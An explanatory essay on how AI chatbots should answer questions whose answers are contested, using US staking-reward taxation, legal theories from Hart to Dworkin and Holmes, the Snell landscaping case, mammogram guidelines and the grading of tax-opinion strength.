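# How AI systems should answer when the right answer depends on contested interpretation

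## Settled and contested answers in tax, law and medicine

Many of the questions people ask AI chatbots about tax, law and medicine have a settled answer, one that all competent experts would give because the governing sources leave no serious room for another. Others have a contested answer, meaning that experts who know the facts and have read the sources still disagree, usually over how to interpret a rule, a court precedent or a clinical guideline and apply it to the case. Each defensible way of doing that is a reading. A user can incur a penalty by relying on a chatbot that presents one reading of a contested rule as settled law. Attaching warnings to every answer, however, makes a chatbot little help with the many questions that any accountant or pharmacist could answer in a sentence.

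Sorting questions into the two kinds is harder than it sounds, partly because both kinds can sit inside a single question.

### A question about staking

A user in the United States who has earned cryptocurrency by "staking" might ask a chatbot whether tax is due when the coins arrive or only when the user sells them. A cryptocurrency keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update together. On some blockchains, people can stake their coins, or put them up as collateral, for a chance to confirm new transactions. They receive new coins if they confirm correctly, but can lose part of their stake if they cheat or fail.

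Half of the question has an easy answer, which is that a gain on the sale of the coins is taxable. The tax code lists gains from dealings in property as income, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has treated cryptocurrency as property since 2014. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares legal analysis for Congress, noted in September 2026 that the US Tax Court has established this for sales of digital assets. Even the taxpayers suing the government over staking accept it, since they argue that tax is due at the sale and not before.

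The other half is whether the new coins are income on the day they arrive. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2023-14* (2023) sets out the agency's position using a hypothetical case. A taxpayer owns 300 coins, stakes 200 and receives 2 as a reward, but for a brief period cannot sell or otherwise dispose of those 2. Under the ruling, the taxpayer gains "dominion and control" over the 2 coins on the day the restriction ends, and their market value on that day is income for that year. The phrase derives from a 1955 Supreme Court decision, *Glenshaw Glass*, which described income as a clearly realized gain in wealth over which the taxpayer has complete dominion.

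The rival reading is that the 2 coins are new property, and that a person who makes new property owes no tax on it until it is sold, just as a farmer owes none when the wheat comes up. The Blockchain Association (2026) and two other industry groups argued this to a federal court in May 2026.

Suppose each coin is worth $50 when the restriction ends, and the taxpayer sells both a year later at $70 each. Under the IRS's reading, the taxpayer has $100 of income in the first year. That $100 becomes the coins' "basis", the amount a seller subtracts from the sale price, so selling them for $140 adds a gain of $40. Under the rival reading, the taxpayer has no income in the first year and $140 when the coins are sold. The total is the same, but the timing differs. If the price has instead dropped to $10 each by the time of the sale, the IRS's reading gives $100 of income followed by a loss of $80.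 Individuals can deduct only $3,000 of net capital losses a year from their other income, so someone with large rewards could owe tax on wealth they no longer have.

Joshua and Jessica Jarrett have been trying for years to get a court to choose between the two readings. In 2019 Joshua Jarrett used his own holdings and computing power to obtain 8,876 new coins of the cryptocurrency Tezos. The couple paid the tax and sued to get it back. The government then sent them the refund, the trial court dismissed the case as moot, and a federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2023. The Journal of Accountancy's *Cryptoasset staking challenge dismissed as moot after government's concession* noted that this left the underlying issue unresolved. The Jarretts sued again in October 2024 over their 2020 taxes.

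In June 2026, while that second suit was under way, Judge Pugh (2026) ruled for the IRS against another couple in *Paschall v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court's first decision on staking rewards. Alvie Paschall held coins on eToro, a trading platform that staked its customers' holdings unless they opted out, and received rewards worth $33,354 in 2021. The Paschalls argued that he lacked control over the coins because eToro had for a time stopped him from moving them to another platform. Pugh replied that Paschall could have sold them for cash on any day. The couple also compared the rewards to a stock dividend paid in extra shares, which is generally not income. But such a dividend doesn't change any shareholder's fraction of the company, and the rewards increased Paschall's fraction of all the coins in existence. Finally, the couple compared the rewards to a baker's cake. Pugh answered that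 stakers create nothing by themselves, because the network's software grants the coins in exchange for a service. Paschall did not run the staking operation and had no say in whether or when new coins appeared.

That nearly settles the question for someone in Paschall's position, but several features of the case weaken it as a guide to others. The couple had no lawyer, the two sides agreed on all the facts in advance, and Pugh remarked twice that the lack of expert testimony limited the analysis. Forst, McElroy and colleagues point out in *Paschall* that the agreed facts included the statement that Paschall did not create new assets, which is the point the Jarretts dispute. Forst and McElroy's law firm, Fenwick & West, represents taxpayers in a related case, so they are not neutral. EY's *Tax Court confirms staking rewards are taxable upon receipt* (2026) adds that Joshua Jarrett, unlike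 Paschall, says he took part in confirming transactions himself, on his own equipment. Jones Day's *Tax Court Holds Staking Rewards Are Gross Income Upon Receipt* (2026) describes the question as "far from closed".

The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of September 2, 2026, both sides in the second Jarrett suit had asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the requests were still pending. A ruling in late 2026 would not settle the question, because the loser can appeal and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

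Experts also disagree about whether the question is open. In Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Lawsuits Seek to Shape Tax Treatment of Newly Made Tokens* (2026), which appeared a week before the Paschall decision, the tax lawyer Jason Schwartz finds the IRS's guidance inadequate and at times contradictory, and believes that the Constitution bars a tax on newly made property in the hands of its first owner. Omri Marian, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, sees no open question, only an industry looking for an exemption. According to the article, Marian bases this partly on the Jarretts' loss in their earlier case, which is weak support because they got their money back and no judge reached their argument. Marian's broader suspicion is harder to dismiss. Most of the people who call the question open represent, advise or lobby for those who would gain from a different answer,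 and being able to afford a lawsuit does not make a dispute genuine. The answer is probably contested, but the IRS's reading is much stronger than the alternative for people who stake through a platform, and stronger by a smaller margin for people who run the machinery themselves. Tax advisers have graded scales for this kind of judgment. Legal philosophers disagree about whether one reading is nonetheless the *right* one.

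### Which sources count, and for how much

US tax law ranks its authorities, the sources that count towards an answer. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes passed by Congress and then Treasury regulations, which bind taxpayers as long as they fit the statute. Revenue rulings, such as the one on staking, rank lower still. *IRS rules on treatment of cryptocurrency validation rewards*, by the accounting firm RSM, explains that these rulings lack the force of regulations, but that IRS agents and taxpayers can rely on them as precedents in similar cases. They do not bind judges. Pugh cited the staking ruling "only for completeness" and recalled that the weight of any revenue ruling depends on how persuasive it is and how consistently the agency has held its position. What an IRS employee tells a caller ranks near the bottom. *Tax Court Ruling* (Berry, 2026) describes a case in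 which the Tax Court held that such spoken advice is not legally binding.

Court decisions differ in legal weight. Judges must follow statutes, but they also decide what the statutes mean. The Supreme Court's interpretation binds every other court, and each regional federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its region. The Tax Court, which hears tax cases from the whole country, treats its full "division" opinions as precedent unless a higher court has ruled otherwise, but does not treat its "memorandum" opinions as controlling. *Paschall* is a memorandum opinion. It is recent, deals only with staking, and will probably appear near the top of any search for the user's question, but it carries less legal weight than an old Supreme Court case that doesn't mention computers.

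A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations from a panel of experts, who review the research, estimate the benefits and harms of a treatment or test, and decide whether to recommend it and for whom. Several bodies may issue guidelines on the same topic. In the United States these include the Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer body that the government convenes, as well as charities and medical specialty societies. Unlike courts, which are ranked, none of these bodies can overrule another, so a patient who finds two of them in disagreement has no higher authority to appeal to. A guideline is also not binding in the way a statute is, and a doctor may depart from it when a particular patient's circumstances give a reason to.

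An institution with enough authority can settle a legal question even if half the profession thinks the result is wrong, whereas a medical question stays open until the evidence is strong enough for the panels to agree. Congress could settle the staking question at any time. The proposed Digital Asset PARITY Act would let taxpayers defer the income from staking rewards for up to five years, which would give the user's question a settled answer and largely reverse the one Pugh gave.

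Either kind of settled answer can become contested again. In 2016 the Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. Large trials then found that the benefit, which has to be weighed against a risk of bleeding, was smaller than the panel had expected. In 2022 it advised people aged 60 and over not to start aspirin for this purpose and left the choice to the individual between 40 and 59. In law, a higher court can abandon an old rule. For forty years federal judges deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and taxpayers began to cite the decision against IRS guidance. The Paschalls did so too, though Pugh found no need to address the point. New technology can also reopen a question without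 any change in the law, as blockchain rewards did by raising the question of whether they resemble a cake.

### Where disagreement comes from

Some disputes come from ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning. In a well-known New York case of 1960, a Swiss company had ordered "chicken" and received old stewing hens. The buyer took the word to mean young birds fit for frying, the seller took it to mean any chicken, and the trade used it both ways. Such a dispute ends once someone establishes which meaning the word had in the contract.

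A vague term, by contrast, has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Under the tax regulations, a person has not yet received income if their control over it is subject to a "substantial limitation or restriction." In the IRS's hypothetical case, a complete bar on disposing of the coins is substantial, but in *Paschall* a bar on moving coins to another platform was not. A platform that let its customers sell only a small amount each week would fall somewhere between these cases, and a dictionary definition of "substantial" would not settle whether its limit qualified.

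Authorities can also conflict. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events, maintains that federal law shields its sports contracts from state betting laws. By late September 2026, three federal appeals courts had ruled on the matter and only one had sided with Kalshi, according to The Block's *Kalshi loses appeal over Ohio and Tennessee sports betting laws* (2026). Lawyers call this a circuit split. A lawyer in Ohio and a lawyer in the region where Kalshi won can both read the precedents correctly and give their clients opposite advice. Courts could also split over staking, because the Paschalls lived in California and the Jarretts sued in Tennessee, so appeals in the two cases would go to different courts.

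Finally, experts may agree on the evidence but weigh values differently. Mammograms for women in their forties prevent some deaths from breast cancer but also cause false alarms, biopsies and treatment of tumors that would never have done harm. In 2024 the Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. In 2015 the American Cancer Society recommended one every year from 45, with the option of starting at 40. The panels estimate the effects somewhat differently, but much of their disagreement is about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one death, which further trials can't settle.

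Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. The staking question is mostly about vagueness, since both sides accept roughly the same idea of income but disagree about whether it includes property that did not exist the day before. It also involves an argument about values. Amanda Parsons, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Government that agencies are better placed than courts to decide such matters, while the industry's lobbyists stress that the present treatment discourages people from using the technology.

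### What only looks like a contest

Three other conditions produce uncertain or conflicting answers, and each calls for a different remedy.

The user may have left out a fact, such as whether the coins came through a platform or from the user's own machine, or whether the user could sell them before the end of the year. If two experts would agree once they knew the missing fact, the answer is not contested, and the chatbot should ask for the fact or answer for each possibility. Staking is difficult because it involves both missing facts and real dispute. On the IRS's own reading, a user who could not dispose of the rewards until January has no income from them in December. But if the user ran the equipment personally, the answer is still contested even after the chatbot learns that fact.

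Sources may appear to conflict only because one is out of date. EY's alert of June 17, 2026 gave September 29 as the trial date in the second Jarrett suit, but the Congressional Research Service reported on September 2 that no trial date had been set. A chatbot should check the dates on the documents rather than present the two reports as competing views.

Or the chatbot may be wrong. Suppose it tells the user that a federal appeals court held that staking rewards are tax-free until sold. The court held only that the Jarretts' first case was over because they had their refund. No competent expert who had read the decision would defend the chatbot's version, so it is an error rather than a minority reading, even if the conclusion it supports is respectable. This is the hardest of the three for a user to catch, because a false account of a real case and a fair account of a weak argument can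 look identical.

### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To answer a question, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many current models write out pages of intermediate reasoning in the same way before they answer.

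The program usually picks the next word partly by chance, which is called sampling. Suppose that after the words "staking rewards become taxable when you" a model gives "receive" a probability of 0.7 and "sell" a probability of 0.3. If a researcher runs the same question a hundred times, around seventy answers will continue with "receive" and thirty with "sell". The share of runs that give the most frequent answer, here about 70%, is the model's stability on that question. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice depends on chance. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, at T = 0.5 "receive" rises to about 0.84, and as T approaches zero the program picks "receive" almost every time. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge of tax law, so an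 answer that never varies may be the result of a low temperature rather than a settled rule.

A model whose training text ended in early 2026 contains nothing about *Paschall*. To address such gaps, many products add retrieval, in which a search program looks for relevant documents on the web or in a legal database and gives the model passages from them along with the user's question. This helps with outdated information, but it also makes the answer depend on what the search finds. A model given only the IRS's ruling will most likely report that the coins are taxable on receipt. If the search also returns the Jones Day commentary, the same model may well call the matter open.

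Finally, developers train the model on rated answers. After the first stage of training, they have people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. They train a second program to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In other versions, another AI model does the rating, or a program checks each answer against a key. The model drifts towards whatever the raters reward, and this affects how it handles disagreement. If they like a crisp verdict, it will learn to give verdicts, and if they punish anything that might turn out wrong, it will learn to hedge on the sale of the coins as well as on their receipt. An answer key needs one correct entry for each question, and nobody can yet provide one for the Jarretts' question without taking a side.

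## Whether a contested question has a right answer

An answer key might have no entry for the Jarretts' question for either of two reasons. There may be a right answer that experts have not yet agreed on, or the law may leave the question open until a court or Congress settles it, so that no right answer exists yet. Legal philosophers have debated which view is correct since the nineteenth century, and since 1958 much of the debate has been about a hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park.

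Suppose a sign at the gate forbids vehicles, and a parent asks whether a child may drive a battery-powered toy car inside. The answer an honest adviser can give depends on which theory of law is true.

### Hart's park

The example of a rule banning vehicles from a park comes from the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he observed that the rule plainly forbids an automobile, but that it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. People could not make rules for one another unless general words had standard instances that nobody doubts. Hart called these the "core of settled meaning", and he called the surrounding cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others, the "penumbra". Logic cannot settle these cases, since it shows that the rule bans the toy car *if* the toy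 car is a vehicle, but not whether it is one. Somebody has to decide that and take responsibility for the consequences. A judge who does so sensibly, with the rule's social aims in view, adds to the law rather than just reporting it.

Judges can disguise the choice by treating some features of an ordinary car as a definition, so that a vehicle is anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself. That definition bans the electric toy car and allows bicycles and airplanes. Hart thought a judge who decided so blindly might as well toss a penny.

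On this view, the adviser can truthfully tell the parent that no answer is fixed yet, but should simply say no to someone asking about the family car. Hart warned American lawyers in particular against becoming preoccupied with the penumbra, and a chatbot that hedged about the family car would make the same mistake.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that a rule's words don't settle even the core cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller is right, a chatbot can't separate settled answers from contested ones by checking whether the words are clear. Hart conceded part of this in 1983, writing that a legal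 system often has resources besides a rule's words for determining what the rule covers.

### Dworkin's right answers

Hart considered a rival view that the rule's purposes are part of the law, so a judge who decides about the toy car only draws out what was "latent" in the rule. He found this mysterious and preferred to call laws "incurably incomplete". Ronald Dworkin later developed the rival view into a full theory.

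In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin imagines a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited skill and patience. Hercules lists the readings that might decide a case and discards any that fit too little of the existing statutes and precedents. If several remain, he picks the one that gives the best moral justification of the law as a whole. In Dworkin's main example, an English case, a woman was at home when her family was in a car crash. She learned at the hospital that one daughter had died, and sued for the shock. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident or came upon the scene. Those decisions might rest on a principle that covers only people at the scene, or on one that covers any foreseeable shock. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the case as one where several resolutions fit precedent. Dworkin holds that one of them is still better than the others.

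Dworkin had two main arguments that hard legal cases have right answers. First, lawyers and judges argue these cases as if there were something to get right, even when no rule settles the matter. Second, if a judge makes new law, the loser is penalized for breaking a duty that did not exist at the time. The usual objection is that a conservative version of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would reach different results from a liberal one, and no test could show which had erred. Dworkin answered that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. The claim that neither reading is right goes further than admitting you don't know which is right, and it needs an argument like any other legal claim.

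The park rule is presumably meant to keep people safe and the park quiet. A toy car moving at walking pace threatens neither, so the parent's adviser can say "probably allowed". Here "probably" expresses the adviser's doubt about something that is already true or false.

### How much the law leaves open

Some scholars think the law settles far less than either Hart or Dworkin supposed. In the late 1970s and 1980s, members of the critical legal studies movement argued that a skilled lawyer can use the existing rules to justify a ruling for either side in any case. Even in a seemingly clear case, such as driving a family car into a park that bans vehicles, an adviser who believed this could not say that the law forbids it, only that no judge is likely to rule otherwise.

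Lawrence Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) replied by distinguishing three possibilities. The law is *determinate* for a case if the legal materials support exactly one outcome, *indeterminate* if they support every imaginable outcome, and *underdeterminate* if they support more than one but not all. The toy car case is most likely underdeterminate. A court might clear the parent or impose whatever small fine the ordinance allows, but it could not send the parent to prison. Staking is similar, since neither side thinks the coins escape tax altogether.

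This seems right, though incomplete. The strong thesis draws on litigated disputes, which are the hard ones, and overlooks easy cases, such as the millions of drivers who keep their cars out of parks. Solum's distinction also lets the adviser improve on "no answer is fixed yet" by saying "the rule doesn't settle whether the toy car is allowed, but the worst you face is a fine."

### Holmes and prediction

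In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, proposed skipping the question of whether there is a right answer. He invited the reader to look at law as a bad man would, caring nothing for principles and wanting only to know what the courts will do to him. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious."

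The adviser's sentence is now "a court would probably let the child drive." Events can prove this prediction wrong, which is a merit. It also makes clear that the answer depends on which court decides and when, which a client with a case in a circuit split needs to know. But it's no use to the judge, who can't decide a case by predicting the decision. It also blurs the difference between what the rule allows and what goes unenforced, which matters to anyone who wants to obey the rule. No court will ever hear about the toy car, because no park keeper will report a four-year-old, but that doesn't show that the toy car is allowed.

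Karl Llewellyn, one of the "realist" scholars who followed Holmes, gave the boldest version of the theory in 1930, when he wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. Hart records that Llewellyn later called these "unhappy words", because one purpose of law is to control the officials.

### The trampoline

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he wanted his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word. A trial judge consulted dictionaries and ruled that the work was not landscaping.

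In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Snell without deciding the contested meaning of "landscaping." His insurance application had asked whether his work included building or erecting recreational or playground equipment, and he had answered no. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court held that Snell would lose even if "landscaping" were ambiguous and the judges read it in his favor. The outcome did not depend on the word's meaning, although later writers often say it did.

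Judge Kevin Newsom joined that ruling and wrote a separate opinion about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping" before this way out appeared. Requiring natural materials would exclude walkways. Requiring an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done himself and considered landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why. Half in jest, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Its definition covered both practical and aesthetic changes to land, and mentioned paths and fences. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT said yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard said the answer depends on whether the word is defined broadly or narrowly, set out both definitions in a table, and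 concluded that "there is no right or wrong answer".

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) say this exercise assumes that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can reliably supply it. They object that ChatGPT gave an "unqualified" conclusion and hid the rival readings, an instance of what they call ambiguity collapse. But in the transcript in the court's appendix, ChatGPT said "can be considered", which is weaker than "is". Their account also omits that Bard laid out the rival readings. Newsom, too, assumed less than the criticism suggests. He decided afterwards that only the general question about meaning had been proper to ask, recommended trying several models and wordings, and insisted that no judge should apply a chatbot's definition mechanically.

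Still, people who put such questions to a chatbot often do make these assumptions, so they are worth testing. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue against the first in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Newsom is a textualist, a judge who holds that the ordinary meaning of a law's words governs. Textualists usually define that meaning as what a reasonable reader would understand, and somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable and how much context such a reader has. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justices Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex". Gorsuch concluded that the ban protects gay and transgender employees, and Alito disagreed. They differed over whether public attitudes in 1964 are part of the context, and no survey or language model can settle that.

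This is a good argument against treating ordinary meaning as a fact you can look up, but it doesn't show that *Bostock* had no right answer. Dworkin agreed that interpretation requires value judgments and thought that some of those judgments are correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sensibly set that debate aside in a footnote and claim only that legal materials sometimes don't determine a result, which Solum calls underdeterminacy.

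Hart's essay contains a different objection, that taking whatever a word suggests to ordinary people outside the law is one way of fixing its meaning blindly. Hart allowed one defense, that it may be fairer to hold people to the everyday sense of a criminal statute. One could defend ordinary meaning in insurance similarly, since customers read their policies in everyday English. But then ordinary meaning governs because of a judgment about fairness, and a chatbot's definition of "landscaping" does not supply that judgment.

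Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, dispute the second assumption. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 the Snell questions 1,000 times. With Newsom's wording, the model answered "yes" twice as often as "no". When they began with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered "no" six times as often as "yes". That model is obsolete, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Their other complaint, which will apply to future models too, is that we can't show that a model interprets correctly without correct interpretations to compare it with. Newsom compared the chatbots' answers with his own sense of English. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the files of 37 Supreme Court cases, and it decided 27 of them as the Court had. But Unikowsky often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive than the Court's, and anyone who judges the Court's reasoning this way can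 no longer use its rulings to measure accuracy. Surveys of ordinary speakers can measure how people use a word, but not what the law requires. Later in 2024, Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means, in the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Pruss and Allen recount that the models consistently described some tangible force. Newsom's court still upheld the robber's longer sentence, because its own precedent required it.

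Holmes's theory avoids most of this difficulty. If the question is what a court will do, the court's ruling is the correct answer by definition, and 27 out of 37 is a meaningful score. A model's forecasts are therefore easier to check than its interpretations.

Neither chatbot took the insurance application or Alabama law into account. A landscaper in Snell's position who got Bard's table would have learned that the word has two readings, but would still have expected too much from the policy. A chatbot would have helped the landscaper more by asking to see the paperwork than by applying any theory of meaning.

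### Is the model a judge or an adviser?

Caputo argues that AI models are "actually acting like judges", not merely helping them. Training data guides a model as precedent guides a judge, a prompt resembles a new case, and the output resembles a ruling. Precedent and training data often support several answers, so the choice among them has to rest on something else. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers in the light of written principles, and pairs the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy with methods that guide a model by example cases. Caputo also borrows Hart's explanation that rule-makers can't foresee everything because they don't know future facts and their aims are partly unformed. For example, whoever banned vehicles from the park had probably never weighed its peace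 and quiet against a child's pleasure in riding in an electric car.

The comparison works best where a model's output decides something. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts", which a new state law prohibited. Some books, including the Bible, are borderline, and Hart's point that someone must take responsibility for the choice applies directly. The comparison works less well for a chatbot that advises a taxpayer, because the chatbot's answer, unlike a judge's ruling, doesn't change the taxpayer's legal position. If Hart is right that hard cases call for discretion, that discretion belongs to the court, and the chatbot should describe how the court might use it. Training data is also an imperfect counterpart to precedent, because courts rank their authorities, while a model may learn from a Supreme Court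 opinion and a forum post in the same way.

### Evidence and values in medicine

Questions that have a right answer are easier to identify in medicine than in law. Suppose two panels consider regular mammograms for women in their forties, and both expect 500 false alarms per 1,000 women. One panel expects the screening to prevent one death per 1,000 women. The other trusts the trials less and expects it to prevent one per 2,000. Their disagreement has a right answer, whatever philosophers think about law, because the screening has some actual effect that larger trials could measure, so "probably one death prevented per 1,000 women" is an ordinary factual claim.

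Whether a woman should have the mammogram is a separate question, because it also depends on how much she minds a false alarm. If we ignore the other harms, screening is worth it to her when the deaths prevented exceed 500 × *r*, where *r* is how bad she considers a false alarm as a fraction of how bad she considers a death from breast cancer. That means *r* must be below 1/500 on the first panel's estimate and below 1/1,000 on the second's. A woman who puts *r* at 1/5,000 should have the mammogram whichever panel is right, and one who puts it at 1/100 should decline. The panels' disagreement affects the decision only for women whose *r* falls between the two thresholds.

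A panel that advises millions of people has to assume a value of *r*, and a follower of Dworkin might say that some assumptions are more defensible than others. But an individual patient can largely do the weighing herself, so "it depends on how much false alarms would trouble you" answers her question truthfully. Tax law is different because a taxpayer's preference for one reading doesn't affect which reading is correct. In medicine, a chatbot should say which part of a disagreement is about facts, report the estimates, and help the patient weigh the rest.

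### What the theories change in practice

Often the theories make no difference to what an AI system should say. On all but the most radical view, a rule against vehicles in the park bans the family car. Under every theory, a missing fact, an outdated source or an invented ruling is a different problem from a contested interpretation. An AI system can also forecast rulings under any of the theories, since judges with discretion tend to use it in familiar ways. Followers of Hart, Dworkin and Holmes could all accept the answer "A court would probably side with the IRS on platform staking, for these reasons, and here is the best argument against."

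Bard's claim that there is "no right or wrong answer" is different, because it takes a side on whether contested questions have right answers. Dworkin would call it false, and even on Hart's view it is true only until a court rules. A chatbot loses nothing by saying instead that experts disagree, and naming the courts that have ruled and the questions they left open.

A percentage can also be ambiguous. Suppose a tax adviser believes that the IRS's reading is 60% likely to be correct but that a court is 90% likely to adopt it, because judges are wary of upsetting the agency's system. On Dworkin's theory, both estimates make sense, but they measure different things. On Hart's theory, if the question lies in the penumbra, there is no correct reading, so the 60% doesn't measure anything. If a chatbot says only "75% confident", the user can't tell which kind of estimate it means. The chatbot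 should usually forecast what a court would decide, because that estimate makes sense on every theory and the user can act on it.

The theories also matter when a user asks which reading is *right*. On Dworkin's view, a model can argue for one reading as a claim about what the law already is, while on Hart's, it would be recommending what the law should become. The model can give an opinion either way, as long as it keeps the opinion separate from the forecast.

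A taxpayer who hears Hart's sentence, "no answer is fixed yet," may mistake it for permission to choose. But the Tax Court ruled in 2026 on coins that Alvie Paschall had received in 2021. The Paschalls owed the same tax whether Judge Pugh found the law that had applied all along or made it five years later.

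## How professionals grade the strength of a contested position

A taxpayer who takes the losing side of a contested tax question owes the tax, with interest, and may also owe a penalty, depending largely on how well legal authority supported the position. US tax advisers therefore have to tell clients how strong an argument is before any court has ruled on it, and they use a ranked set of standard phrases. Panels that write clinical guidelines also grade their advice, but they use a quite different system.

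### The phrases tax advisers use

The highest grade is "will", as in "the merger will be tax-free." Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, takes it to mean no material risk of being wrong, though not a guarantee, because a judge could in theory decide anything. The next grade down is "should", which advisers use to predict that the position will probably succeed, with a risk of failure too large to ignore, rather than to say what the law ought to be. Both words get their meanings from custom, since no statute or regulation defines them, and Rothman considers "should" one of the vaguest grades.

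The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax* defines "more likely than not" as a greater than 50% likelihood that a position would be upheld, and places "substantial authority" one step lower. A position has substantial authority if the weight of the authorities for it is "substantial in relation to" the weight of those against it. An adviser has to consider the authorities on both sides and weigh each by its relevance, reasoning and document type. A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling, which the IRS issues to a single taxpayer. Private letter rulings more than ten years old generally carry very little weight. A well-reasoned reading of the statute can provide substantial authority even if no court or agency has addressed the point.

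Under the same regulation, more than one position on a question can have substantial authority. This is about as close as tax law comes to officially describing a contested answer, but the regulation does not count treatises, journal articles or the opinions of tax professionals as authorities. The sources they cite may count. Even if every tax professor in the country thought a question was open, that alone would not give a taxpayer substantial authority.

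The American Bar Association introduced "realistic possibility of success" in 1985 as the minimum standard for a lawyer advising on a tax return. Rothman recounts that the association thought many lawyers had stretched the older minimum, "reasonable basis", to cover almost any claim that might get past an audit. The Code of Federal Regulations later defined a realistic possibility as roughly a one-in-three chance or better, in the judgment of someone who knows tax law, but the Treasury has since withdrawn that definition. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, accountants' professional standards still apply the realistic-possibility standard where the tax authority has set none of its own.

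"Reasonable basis" is the lowest grade that helps a taxpayer much. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011) describes it as a "relatively high standard", well above "not frivolous", and a merely arguable position does not meet it. A position generally qualifies if it is reasonably based on at least one recognized authority.

Clients often ask for numbers. Rothman dislikes giving them, but guesses that experienced tax lawyers, if forced to, would average close to the figures below. The law firm Wood LLP offers its own in *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* and *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, and the two articles give different figures for reasonable basis.

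| Grade | Where its meaning comes from | Rothman | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Custom | 90–95% or more | "Nearly assured" |
| Should | Custom | 70–75% | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Regulation | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Regulation, with no percentage | 35–40% | About 40% |
| Realistic possibility | Ethics rules and a former regulation | One in three | – |
| Reasonable basis | Regulation, with no percentage | 20–30% | One in three, or 20–25% |

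A chatbot that tells a user "substantial authority means a 40% chance" is presenting a custom as law. The percentages also make two different kinds of standard look alike. "More likely than not" is a forecast of whether the position would survive a challenge, whereas "substantial authority" compares the weight of sources. Advisers convert that comparison into a probability because clients want one.

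### Penalties and disclosure

Suppose a self-employed photographer claims a disputed deduction and reports $22,000 of tax. A court later rejects the deduction, and the correct tax is $30,000. An individual's understatement is "substantial" if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, which here is $3,000. The photographer's $8,000 understatement exceeds both, so the penalty is 20% of it, or $1,600, on top of the unpaid tax and interest.

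If the deduction had substantial authority, the penalty doesn't apply, even if the photographer didn't disclose the item. If it had only a reasonable basis, the photographer avoids this penalty if they disclosed the position with the return. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8275* (2024) require enough information for the agency to identify the item, its amount and the nature of the controversy. For some common items, a properly completed return counts as disclosure. If neither route is available, the photographer can still argue reasonable cause and good faith, usually supported by a professional's written opinion. Grades of "should" and "will" give no extra protection from penalties under these rules. Clients pay for them because a contract requires them or because they want reassurance.

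A separate 20% penalty covers negligence and disregard of rules. A position with a reasonable basis is not negligent, even if the taxpayer doesn't disclose it. Contradicting a published revenue ruling can count as disregard unless the position has a realistic possibility of being sustained, or the taxpayer discloses it and has a reasonable basis. Someone who reports staking rewards only when they are sold contradicts such a ruling. The 2011 text of this rule cites another regulation for the one-in-three definition of "realistic possibility", but that regulation no longer contained the definition by then.

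Tax preparers face a penalty of their own, the greater of $1,000 or half their income from the return. An accountant who charged the photographer $3,000 would risk $1,500. The preparer rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) follow the same pattern. A position needs either substantial authority or a reasonable basis with disclosure. For tax shelters and certain transactions that the IRS requires taxpayers to report, the preparer must reasonably believe that the position is more likely than not correct, even if it is disclosed.

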